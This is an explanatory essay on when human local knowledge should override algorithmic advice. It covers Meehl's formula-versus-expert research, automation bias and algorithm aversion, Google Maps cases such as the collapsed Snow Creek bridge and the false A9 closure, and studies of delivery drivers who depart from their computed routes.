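# When algorithms should override local human knowledge: navigation, delivery routing and clinical decision tools

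## Statistical judgement, local knowledge and automation bias

Navigation apps, delivery planners and clinical decision tools use records of many past cases to give advice about the current one. A navigation app estimates travel times from the movements of other people's phones and shows the fastest route. A hospital's risk score combines age, diagnoses and test results into a probability that a patient will get worse or be readmitted. The person who receives the advice often knows something that isn't in the tool's data, and is usually free to ignore the advice.

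Suppose an app directs a driver down a riverside lane after two days of rain, and she remembers that the lane flooded after the last such storm. In a hospital, a score puts an elderly diabetic man at low risk of readmission if he goes home today, but his doctor has just heard from a neighbour that the man's wife, who measured out his insulin, died last month. The driver and the doctor both doubt the advice. Should they follow it or their own judgement?

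The output is the route, risk score, alert, diagnosis or recommendation that a tool gives its user. Local knowledge means facts about this place, patient or moment that a person has and the tool lacks, such as the flooded lane or the wife's death. An override occurs when the person acts against the output, as when the driver turns round or the doctor keeps the man in hospital. The output prevails when it displaces the person's judgement.

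Psychologists began studying this question long before cars had computers on the dashboard. Their research has found that formulas predict at least as well as experts in far more settings than most experts believe. But people using an automated aid also follow it into mistakes they would rarely make alone.

### Why formulas tend to beat experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated the facts about a person from the method used to combine them into a prediction. In the clinical method, a human judge thinks over the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method (also called "actuarial" or "mechanical"), an equation, table or program combines the facts, and the same facts always yield the same answer. Both methods can use subjective impressions as well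 as measurements. For example, an equation can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several early comparisons. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, which the count could not do. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both inputs, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page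 form and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

About 20 such studies existed by 1954, and on Grove and Meehl's corrected count, the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every one. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with analysing even-handedly how clinicians reason.

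In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a general scientific audience with "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment", an article in *Science*. The article explains why a formula can judge better than a clinician. Fatigue and the order in which the facts arrive do not affect a formula. It weights each fact by how well that fact has predicted the outcome, whereas a clinician may give weight to something vivid that predicts nothing. Clinicians also get poor feedback. Many never learn what happened to the people they judged, and some of their predictions help cause the outcomes that seem to confirm them.

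The broadest test is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies, by Grove, Zald and colleagues. Grove and Meehl had described its design and first results in 1996. The team searched for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour for the same people. They found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, on outcomes ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. For each study they took the median difference between the two methods, and they counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

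By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common, so they did not reveal a field in which experts have an advantage. Experience and years of training made little or no difference. Aegisdottir (2006) later reviewed 67 mental health studies and found a similar margin, 13%, in the most rigorous group.

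The meta-analysis's selection criteria bear directly on local knowledge. It included studies in which the clinician had more information than the formula, but excluded any in which each had facts that the other lacked. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians did have extra facts, yet they still seldom outperformed the formula. Kuncel (2013), summarising earlier reviews, attributes this to people being good at gathering information but worse at combining it.

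This evidence has limits as a guide for the driver and the doctor. Nearly half of the studies were ties, and Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because formulas cost less, which is an argument about budgets. None of the evidence concerns roads. Most of the studies also compared an expert alone with a formula alone, whereas the doctor sees the formula's score and decides whether to depart from it.

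Clinicians often told Grove and Meehl that statistical and clinical prediction don't compete, because a sensible professional uses both. Grove and Meehl answer that the two can conflict. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. It has to choose which prediction to follow, and the obvious basis for choosing is each method's track record.

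They are equally quick to dismiss the complaint that statistics describe groups while the doctor treats a unique person. A patient facing surgery wants to know how often the operation works and how often it kills, and would not be satisfied to hear that he is unique. They do concede a real difficulty. Any patient belongs to many groups at once (diabetics, widowers, men over 80), each with its own readmission rate, and the rates don't show which group is the right one for him. Much local knowledge is evidence about which group to use, as when the neighbour's news moves the man from one group to another.

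Clinicians also object that a formula from another clinic may not fit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20% lead over clinicians elsewhere could lose half that lead in a new clinic and still do better, unless there is some positive reason to think the local patients are very different. Anyone in doubt can have a trainee or clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This reply seems right, but it depends heavily on the tally. Without one, a hospital that installs a tool won't know whether it works well on its own patients.

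### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the classic case for an override. In his example, a formula predicts with great success whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Tonight it gives a high probability that he will, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, even though its designer did nothing wrong. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data.

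In a broken-leg case, a rare and decisive fact outside the formula justifies departing from it. The example is persuasive because anyone can verify a plaster cast, and someone wearing one will almost certainly spend the night at home, whatever the other inputs are.

Real cases are rarely that clear. The driver's flooded lane is nearly as clear if she can see the water, but less so if she is only remembering last winter. The doctor's fact is harder to weigh because losing the person who managed his insulin plausibly raises the man's risk, but nobody knows by how much, and a daughter may have taken over the injections. The doctor might also count the man's frailty twice, since the score may already reflect it through his age and earlier admissions.

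Meehl advised going against the formula when the situation is as plain as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom, because people see too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed to research in which clinicians saw the statistical conclusion and were free to depart from it. The clinicians identified too many exceptions, and they overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones. They had a reason for each departure, usually one that sounded good. But almost every patient is unusual in some way, and most unusual features do not change the outcome.

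The warning has limits because it comes from fields in which the formula already included the strongest predictors and surprises were few. Where a tool lacks data on a whole class of facts that change from day to day, such as roadworks or locked gates, exceptions may be routine. How often a person should override a tool therefore depends on which facts it lacks, and general comparisons of experts with formulas cannot establish that.

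### Automation bias

Research on cockpits gives reason to hesitate before concluding from the research on experts and formulas that people should simply defer more to algorithms. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

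The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed these ideas in the 1990s with support from NASA. In Skitka's first experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

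Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that had no announcement, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid improved overall performance but introduced errors that students without it rarely made. Judging a tool only by its average score or only by its worst failures would miss one of these effects.

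People do this partly because they check less when they are busy. The joystick task ran without a break, so every look at a gauge took attention away from it. The aid did not reduce the workload, since students who had it tracked the target no better and reported just as much effort. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had shown in 1993 that people missed failures of an automated system when they had other tasks at the same time, but caught them well when watching the system was their only task.

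Belief in the tool's superiority is another cause. In Skitka's questionnaire, students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both types, with a correlation of 0.59 for commission errors. The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges also made more errors, and this correlation was even stronger, at 0.66 for commission errors. Both correlations come from 39 students who answered questions after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it.

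If diffused responsibility is part of the problem, adding a second person might not help much. Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify. Only teaching them about automation bias and its two types of error helped. This cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still a lot, and did not change omission errors.

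Professionals show the same pattern as students in the laboratory. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots experienced in using computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This second finding came from an analysis after the fact, so it shows only an association. Some pilots also "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared, which suggests that people's later accounts of why they trusted a tool are unreliable.

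These aids were crude by current standards, but the problem persists. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links over-reliance on automated systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. General-purpose AI, which can write, analyse images and answer questions on almost any subject, adds to the problem because its abilities are uneven. In the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these abilities "jagged" because the leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet fail at some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture or reasoning about physical space. Success on hard questions is decent evidence that a human adviser can handle easy ones, but weak evidence that a jagged system can, so users have little basis for deciding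 when to check its answers. Several research teams have since tested over-reliance directly by giving physicians wrong advice from language models.

### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on an algorithm, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in their 2015 paper "Algorithm Aversion". Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a person, for example about how well business school applicants would do. Those who had first watched the model work, errors included, were less willing to bet on it than those who had seen nothing, even when they had also watched it beat the human. They forgave a person's errors more readily than a model's.

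The two experiments found people trusting machines too little and too much, probably in part because they set different tasks. Dietvorst's participants made a considered choice about which forecaster to rely on, with the model's mistakes fresh in their minds, whereas Skitka's students made a hundred small choices with one hand on a joystick. Someone can have a low opinion of a tool and still follow it when busy, and the students' own estimates of the aid's reliability suggest this.

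A sensible overall override rate is weak evidence that people are overriding a tool in the right cases. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of ten, and a doctor overrides it in one case out of ten. The two rates match, but if those are different cases, the doctor has followed every wrong output and rejected an equal number of correct ones.

### Three senses of "bias"

The word "bias" turns up in arguments about all of these tools, and it can refer to three separate faults.

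One kind of bias is skewed error in the model, where mistakes lean in one direction or fall more heavily on some places or patients than on others. If an app gets data from few phones in a rural district, for example, it may keep underestimating travel times there. People can find this fault by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each group, and better data or a correction will often fix it. Public debate about "AI bias" is mostly about this kind. Bengio and colleagues included bias in their 2025 edition but left it out of the 2026 edition, which covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

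Target bias, the systematic error that arises when a model predicts a stand-in for what matters, is harder to spot. The doctor's score predicts readmission, but the doctor wants to know whether the man will be well. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so he counts as a success in the records. A model can predict its stand-in perfectly and still mislead its users. Someone has to check what the predicted outcome measures, because comparing predictions with the records will not expose the problem when the records contain the same stand-in.

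Automation bias is a fault in how people use a tool's output, so it can cause harm even when the model performs as well as its makers claim. Better data will not fix it, and a more accurate tool may make it worse, since users who rarely see errors have less reason to keep looking for them.

Keeping the three apart matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. A hospital might notice that its doctors often override a risk score, attribute this to algorithm aversion, and train them to comply. If the doctors were overriding the score because it measures the wrong thing, the training removes the only correction for that error.

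## Navigation apps: a missing bridge and an open road shown as closed

A navigation app that is right about nearly every road in a country can still make a serious mistake about one. In Hickory, North Carolina, Google Maps still treated a bridge as standing nine years after it had collapsed, according to a lawsuit by the family of a man who drove off the edge. In Perthshire, Scotland, the app showed an open main road as closed, and its users filled a country lane for a weekend. People who lived near each road knew whether it was passable, but the drivers who needed directions were relying on the app.

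### How a route planner works

A route planner stores roads as a network in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a number, usually the minutes a car is likely to need to drive it at that time of day. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total.

A route planner can't try every possible route, because even a small city has far too many. The standard method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. At each step it picks the junction with the shortest known travel time from the start, among those it hasn't yet picked, and checks whether going through it gives a quicker route to its neighbours. Once it picks the destination, no quicker route can exist than the one it has found. Commercial planners speed this up with shortcuts computed in advance, but the principle is the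 same.

Suppose a woman wants to drive from home to town, and the network has six links:

| Link | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Home to the mill | 3 |
| Home to the crossroads | 4 |
| Mill to the crossroads | 2 |
| Mill to town, over the bridge | 5 |
| Crossroads to town, by the main road | 6 |
| Crossroads to town, by the hill lane | 14 |

The bridge fell down last year, and the mapmaker has deleted its link. The planner reaches the mill in 3 minutes and the crossroads in 4. It examines the mill first, but reaching the crossroads through the mill would take 5 minutes, so it keeps the direct 4-minute route. From the crossroads, it reaches town after 10 minutes by the main road or 18 by the hill lane. It correctly recommends the main road.

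Now suppose the mapmaker never deleted the bridge. From the mill, the planner finds a route to town that takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes. Because that is less than 10, it sends her to a bridge that isn't there. If she doesn't see the gap, she drives into the river. If she sees it and it is a minute past the mill, she can turn back and take the crossroads and the main road, arriving after 13 minutes instead of 10.

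This kind of error does harm only on trips where the missing road would be the quickest route. If the map listed the bridge crossing as 8 minutes, the route over it would take 11 minutes and the planner would never suggest it to her. A fallen bridge can therefore stay on a map for years while hardly anyone is directed to it.

The opposite error is to delete the main road while it is open. With the bridge gone too, only the hill lane is left, and the woman gets to town safely in 18 minutes, 8 minutes later than she could have. But everyone else using the app gets the same advice, and with enough cars the lane might take 45 minutes instead of 14.

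The planner may well detect from drivers' phones how slow the lane has become, but it still won't send them back to the main road, because a closed link has no travel time to compare with the lane's. If the app had instead shown the main road as open but jammed, with a travel time of 20 minutes, it would have sent drivers back there as soon as the lane took longer than that.

Google Maps gets information about closures from several sources. According to *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, a TechSpot article by midian182, Google has named individual users, public sources such as transport authorities, and outside data suppliers. *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, from the Serbian news site Kurir, adds anonymised data from users' phones. The phone data mainly supplies travel times, but it can also suggest a closure. If phones suddenly disappear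 from a busy road, something has probably blocked it. A quiet residential street may go hours without a phone even when it is open, so an absence of phones there is very weak evidence of a closure.

Users can also correct one another. Pplware's *O Google Maps enlouqueceu?* describes hazard alerts in which one driver marks an accident and the next drivers to pass confirm it or report that it has gone. This can fail on a large scale. Pplware reports that false accident alerts covered Chicago for more than 17 hours, while Seattle's map had none. The system also depends on people passing the spot, and a false closure diverts many of the drivers who could have reported it.

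### The bridge over Snow Creek

*Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, describes the death of Philip Paxson, a medical device salesman and father of two who drowned on 30 September 2022 while driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party. State troopers found his body in his overturned and partly submerged Jeep in Snow Creek, and said the washed-out road had no barriers or warning signs. The North Carolina State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge, and that the original developer's company had dissolved.

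The bridge had collapsed in 2013, and nobody had repaired it. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* describes a dark, rainy night. Paxson lived about ten minutes away, according to the lawsuit, but was unfamiliar with the neighbourhood.

Paxson's family sued Google and several property management companies for negligence in September 2023. The family holds the companies responsible for the bridge and the land beside it. It alleges that Google Maps directed Paxson over the bridge, and that several people had told Google about the collapse in the years before he died.

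The claim is best documented for one of those people, another Hickory resident whose emails are included in the filing. In September 2020 she used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed by email in November 2020 that it had her report and was reviewing the change. The family says Google did nothing more in the 22 months between that email and Paxson's death.

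The emails are evidence that Google received a warning, but they do not establish what Google did with it, what Paxson's phone showed him that night, or how a court would divide the blame. The family's lawyer, Robert Zimmerman, also alleged to NewsNation that Google continued to send people down the road after the death. Google offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the suit. In 2025 midian182 still described the case as ongoing, and no later report of a verdict or settlement has been found.

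A barrier across the road might have saved Paxson whatever his phone displayed, so the map was at most one of several failures. It is still instructive, because the usual advice to drivers, to use their own judgement, would have done little for him. He was in the dark on a road he didn't know, and he had no information that contradicted the route.

The collapsed bridge in Hickory is a very clear broken-leg case. In Meehl's example, the person who has the formula's prediction also learns about the broken leg, but in Hickory it was a neighbour who knew about the bridge. The neighbour had reported it two years earlier to the only company that could tell every driver.

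### The false closure on the A9

The A9 is the main road north from Perth into the Highlands. On a Friday in September 2026, Google Maps began to show an open section of it as closed and diverted drivers onto the U163, a single-track road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. Most accounts of what followed rely on a BBC report that quoted villagers. Loupia (2026) writes in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the residents of three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes. deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, names Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig among the places affected.

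Cars, campervans, vehicles with trailers and a large coach all took the lane, according to Kurir. When two vehicles meet on a single-track road, one has to reverse to a place wide enough to pass. This works in light traffic, but when both vehicles have queues behind them, neither can move. Some drivers pulled into fields to let others by. A trip of about three miles that normally takes ten minutes took as long as 45.

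The planner's normal travel time for the lane would have been fairly accurate for a lone car, but it would not have indicated how many cars the lane could carry, which residents knew better than anyone. Joanne Boyne told the BBC that she could see why people had followed their navigation, though not why they drove so fast. Her parents, who live beside the road, could not even go out for a walk. The villagers also feared that a fire engine or an ambulance would struggle to reach them.

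Transport Scotland, the government agency for the country's main roads, confirmed that the A9 was open and told drivers not to follow the diversion. Google said that a technical problem had caused the false closure and that the company had removed it. deCourville writes that users still reported traffic problems days after the fix.

Google has not said publicly what the technical problem was. Transport Scotland's *A9 Dualling* (2026) announced roadworks on this part of the A9 from 31 August to 29 September, with overnight traffic signals and a temporary realignment slightly to the west. No one has shown a connection between the works and the false closure. But something similar had happened further south on the A9 a few years earlier, also during a realignment. The Courier, which covers Perthshire, reported that Google Maps had been showing the road as closed since the works began in April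 and sending traffic through villages such as Almondbank.

One possible explanation is that when traffic moves to a new carriageway a few metres away, phone signals disappear from the old link, and a roadworks notice makes a closure look likely. This is a guess, and an unrelated fault could have caused either episode. If it's right, the planner would be most likely to show a false closure where engineers had worked hardest to keep a road open.

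Germany had a much larger false closure on Ascension Day in May 2025, when many Germans were setting out on a four-day break. Google Maps showed long stretches of motorway as closed in the west, north, south-west and centre of the country, as well as roads in Belgium and the Netherlands. midian182 reports that many drivers left the motorways and jammed smaller roads, and that some wondered whether the cause was a terrorist attack or a hack. The fault lasted about two hours. A spokesperson later said that Google had "investigated a technical issue that temporarily showed inaccurate road closures on the map" and had removed them.

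The German closures affected far more people than the Scottish one but ended much sooner. Their size may have helped, because a company can easily tell that its map is wrong when it shows half a country's motorways as shut, while a few miles of closed road in Perthshire look like ordinary roadworks.

Drivers in Germany could also easily check the closures against Apple Maps, Waze (which Google also owns) or traffic reports, all of which showed traffic moving freely. Those who did could stay on a motorway that was probably emptier than usual, since so many others had left it.

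### Why drivers follow the route

The drivers are hard to blame, even though those on the U163 could see that the lane was narrow and those in Germany could have turned on the radio. Most closures that an app shows are presumably real, and a false one looks exactly the same on the screen. Kurir observes that drivers who see a closed main road assume that there has been an accident or that roadworks have begun.

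A driver at the junction cannot easily test that assumption. The A9 in front of her is open, but it would look the same if a lorry had overturned five miles further on. The app is meant to warn her about things she can't see, so not seeing a closure gives her no reason to doubt the warning. Following the diversion is reasonable given what she knows, because if the closure is real and she ignores it, she may sit in a queue for an hour.

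Once she is on the lane, she meets a coach coming the other way, has to reverse, and sees a dozen cars behind her doing the same. She now has local knowledge, at least about the state of the lane, that the app didn't take into account when it chose the route. But turning round on a single-track road is hard, and the app still shows the A9 as closed. Like Skitka's students with their joystick, a driver squeezing past a campervan has little attention to spare for a second map.

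Some drivers keep following a route long after the condition of the road should have made them stop. On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered motorists returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, puts the damage at $5,000. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff had to warn people about the app again in summer 2026.

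Unlike the bridge at Snow Creek, the desert track did exist. The planner's mistake seems to have been treating it as a road suitable for ordinary cars. In *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council*, Hogg (2024) describes navigation apps directing vehicles down a flight of steps. The problem is similar because steps are a valid link for people on foot.

Allen Lin and colleagues looked for patterns in such cases in a paper for CHI 2017, a conference on human-computer interaction. The press had been calling the worst of them "death by GPS". The team collected detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving satellite navigation and sorted them by what happened and by the technology's role. Missing information about road characteristics was a recurring cause. They recommended, among other things, that route planners take account of the weather and give clearer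 instructions in complicated places.

News reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because reporters write about a car that ends up in a river and ignore a driver who turns round and gets home late. The reports also leave out the many trips on which an app steered someone away from a flood or a crash. The study can show how navigation contributes to accidents, but not whether drivers would be safer without it.

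Relying on an app may also leave people with less of the local knowledge they need to overrule it. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of regular drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse when they had to find their own way. Among those retested later, people who had used it more since the first test showed a steeper decline. The heavy users had not rated their sense of direction as poor to begin with, which suggests that the app was the cause. However, the follow-up group was small, and people are not always good judges of their own sense of direction.

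If the effect is real, it matters most on roads that a driver uses often, since nobody remembers a town they have never visited. Someone who has driven the same ten miles for years with spoken directions on may not have noticed a parallel road, and would have no alternative in mind when the directions are wrong.

### Residents who could not correct the map

The people who knew most about these roads lived beside them. They hadn't asked the app for a route, so they had none to override, and the most they could do was try to change the map. According to deCourville, a Google Maps user can do this on a computer by asking for directions, flagging the wrong step and sending feedback, or by choosing a menu option to add or fix a road. A driver stuck on the U163 was in no position to do this. The resident in Hickory used the edit feature and received an email in response two months later.

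Even a correction that goes through may not last, as the earlier trouble on the A9 shows. Perth and Kinross Council and residents contacted Google many times about the false closure near Almondbank. Councillor Claire McLaren told The Courier that each time, the map showed the road as open, then went back to closed within a couple of days. An automatic source probably kept supplying the closure and overwriting the correction. Meanwhile, she said, residents had lost pets and had their parked cars damaged. Google didn't explain the cause but said it had now done background work to fix the problem.

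In Wingate, North Carolina, the misrouted vehicles included ambulances. The farmer Olin Austin told WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* that his neighbours had "tried and tried and tried" to get a private dead-end road off the map. One ambulance repeatedly ran into the dead end until residents led it to the patient. A sign marked the road as private and a dead end, but drivers took it anyway. When a reporter tested the app, it still sent drivers down both of the roads that worried Austin.

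Publicity seems to work better than the official channel. The John Muir Trust, a charity that looks after the upper part of Ben Nevis, Britain's highest mountain, said Google had not answered its attempts to contact the company about a dangerous route. STV News reported the complaint in 2021 in *Google Maps suggests ‘potentially fatal’ route up Ben Nevis*. Google then changed its directions, according to BBC News' *Google Maps updates 'dangerous' Ben Nevis route*.

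Google denied that its walking directions led anyone onto dangerous ground. It said its driving directions had ended at a car park, from which a dotted line on the map showed the distance to the summit, and walkers might have mistaken that line for a path. The app's defenders could therefore say its data were correct, even though a walker could still have followed the line over a cliff. Mountaineers understood the danger because they knew the terrain the line crossed. Google now directs drivers to a visitor centre.

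These stories give a one-sided picture, since successful corrections rarely make the news. Google also has good reason not to accept every report. deCourville recalls that in February 2020 a German artist used 99 phones to make the app show a traffic jam that didn't exist. A resident tired of through traffic could just as easily report a false closure, and if Google believed every such report, it would create more cases like the A9.

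But a report of a missing bridge is easy to check with a photograph or a call to the county, and the app could keep the road closed in the meantime. In the invented example, closing the bridge needlessly delays the driver by 2 minutes, while wrongly showing it as open can kill her. The same precaution on a trunk road would send thousands of vehicles through villages, so how quickly to believe a report should depend partly on how much traffic the road carries and where that traffic would go instead. The road at Snow Creek carries very little traffic, and the A9 carries a great deal.

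Some complaints are harder to resolve because the map may be correct. In July 2025, large numbers of lorries began driving through Lullington, a small village in Somerset, after Google Maps started to suggest it as the shortest way to the town of Frome. Protothema's *Google Maps error flooded a small British village with lorries* (2025) reports damage to bridges and homes along the single-lane road, and the traffic was still a problem in November. The road through Lullington does exist and may be the shortest way, despite the word "error" in the headline.

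Residents of such a village know that the road is too narrow for lorries, and a route planner could use that fact if someone entered it as a width or weight limit. They also know what it's like to have lorries passing a few feet from the front door. A planner that minimises the driver's travel time can't account for that, however accurate its map, because the harm is to people outside the vehicle.

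## Delivery drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers usually know their roads, unlike many of the drivers who follow a navigation app into trouble. A driver who works the same streets for years learns which gate is locked, where a van can stop without blocking traffic and who is never home before noon. Many delivery drivers also get a computed route each morning and often depart from it. Records of their routes show fairly well how often this happens, but they are poor evidence of why drivers do it or whether it helps.

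### Putting the stops in order

Route-planning software starts with the travel time between every pair of stops, which it gets from a road search like the one a navigation app uses. It then looks for the order of stops with the lowest total time or distance, subject to constraints such as promised delivery times. Mathematicians call the basic version the travelling salesman problem. Three stops can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Routes in a large Amazon dataset averaged 148 stops.

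Software is very good at choosing the order of delivery stops. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) ran their program for 20 seconds per route on a laptop, and it found the fastest possible order for all 1,107 Amazon routes they tested. It is harder to ensure that the planner's data match the conditions drivers face during the day.

Suppose a driver sets off from the middle of a long street with three parcels. One is for a house 2 minutes to the west, one for a farm 8 minutes to the west, and one for a pharmacy 3 minutes to the east. She knows that the pharmacy won't open until 10 minutes after she leaves, but the planner doesn't. Leaving aside the time spent at each door, three of her possible orders compare like this:

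| Order | Minutes, by the planner's data | Minutes, with the late opening |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, house, farm | 14 | 21 |
| House, pharmacy, farm | 18 | 21 |
| House, farm, pharmacy | 19 | 19 |

The planner recommends the first order. A driver who always goes to the nearest remaining stop takes the second. The driver who knows about the pharmacy takes the third and finishes soonest, but an analyst with only the planner's data would conclude that she had wasted five minutes.

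Planned routes often leave out things that drivers know. Phillips and Li (2018) note in *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery* that companies often lack the tools to include customers' time windows or congestion patterns. Amazon, in a routing competition announcement quoted by Cook and colleagues, said that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops they can serve together. Drivers may also avoid a street with a school in the morning, or wait to deliver to an office until someone will be there to sign.

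### A soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States

The same two MIT students then examined a year of deliveries by a large soft-drinks company in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018). Unlike most later researchers, they had the planned order of stops that each crew received, so the crews' departures from it are real overrides.

Crews departed from the plan on 75% of 55,525 routes. Some later papers misreport this as 75% of deliveries. The rate was 80% in the United States and 46% in Mexico. When crews departed from the plan, they changed 55% of the legs between stops on average, so they were typically doing more than swapping two neighbouring customers.

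Li and Phillips could predict from a route's features whether the crew would depart from the plan, with 84% accuracy in the United States and 71% in Mexico. The American figure is less impressive because guessing "departs" every time would have been right for about 80% of American routes, whereas always guessing the more common outcome in Mexico would have been right for only 54%. The most useful predictors were the number of postcodes on the route and where its customers were centred.

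The altered routes were 1.7% longer than planned in the United States and 12.1% longer in Mexico. On routes with more customers, drivers left the plan more often and the distance increased by a larger percentage. This fits the earlier evidence that people gather information well but combine it badly. Li and Phillips conclude that leaving the planned route adds no economic value.

That claim is too strong for the American routes. The study measured straight-line distances between stops and did not measure failed deliveries or customer satisfaction. If the 1.7% increase holds on real roads, it adds less than 2 kilometres to a route of average length, and a crew could easily save that much by avoiding one wasted visit. The Mexican increase is closer to 9 kilometres and much harder to explain away. The students also discarded depots and months with no recorded departures because they thought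 the data were probably faulty. If some of those crews really had followed the plan, the 75% is too high.

### Couriers in Shanghai

A more recent study, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), reaches a harsher conclusion. It uses six months of records from the Chinese logistics company Cainiao, covering 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. The records show where couriers went and when, but not the instructions they received on their phones.

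The researchers therefore computed a comparison route. They trained a model on the couriers' past speeds to predict the time between any two stops, used its predictions to find the fastest order for the remaining parcels, and recomputed that order after each delivery. They kept 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops, because their software took too long to solve longer ones exactly.

Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when two parcels were left, where choosing at random would have given 50%, and below 30% when 14 or more were left. The mismatches show how couriers order stops on their own. They can't be counted as overrides, because the couriers may never have seen a route like the computed one.

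To find out why couriers left the planned route, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimated how much each feature of a stop changed its chance of being next. Being next on the computed route multiplied a stop's odds by 1.65. But couriers were more likely to choose another stop if the planned one was more than about 37% further away in both distance and time. They favoured nearby stops even more during the evening rush hour and when many parcels remained. The researchers interpret this as a preference for quick wins.

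Distance mattered much more to the couriers than predicted time, which is odd if they wanted to finish early. This may be partly because the distances came from a map, while the times were a model's estimates. When two related measures both help to predict a choice, a statistical analysis tends to give more weight to the more accurate one.

The model predicted that the couriers' order would take 54% longer than the computed order on the median route, and would match or beat the computed time on only 6% of routes. The median predicted increase was 80% on long routes and 29% on short ones.

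But nobody drove the computed routes. On the routes couriers did drive, the median journey took 51% longer than the model predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers knew no more about traffic than the model did, but it also suggests that the model was too optimistic. Searching for the lowest predicted time makes this worse, because it favours routes whose times the model has underestimated. Breaks shorter than two hours also stayed in the data, so a lunch hour looks like a slow delivery. Couriers probably did lose time by going to the nearest stop, but 54% is likely an overestimate.

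The comparison by experience is weak evidence about veteran couriers. The study counted a courier as experienced after more than 11 days of work, and those days appear to be counted from the start of the data, so someone with ten years on the same streets would begin at zero. The median route loss was almost identical in the two groups, at 54% and 55%. The averages differed more, at 83% for experienced couriers and 125% for the others, because newcomers had more routes with very large losses.

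Experienced couriers also overran the model's predicted times by less, with a median of 48% against 72% for less experienced couriers. Knowing which entrance to use could explain this, since the predicted times included the work at the door. But half the couriers appear in the data for 12 days or fewer, and those who stayed may have been better at the job from the start.

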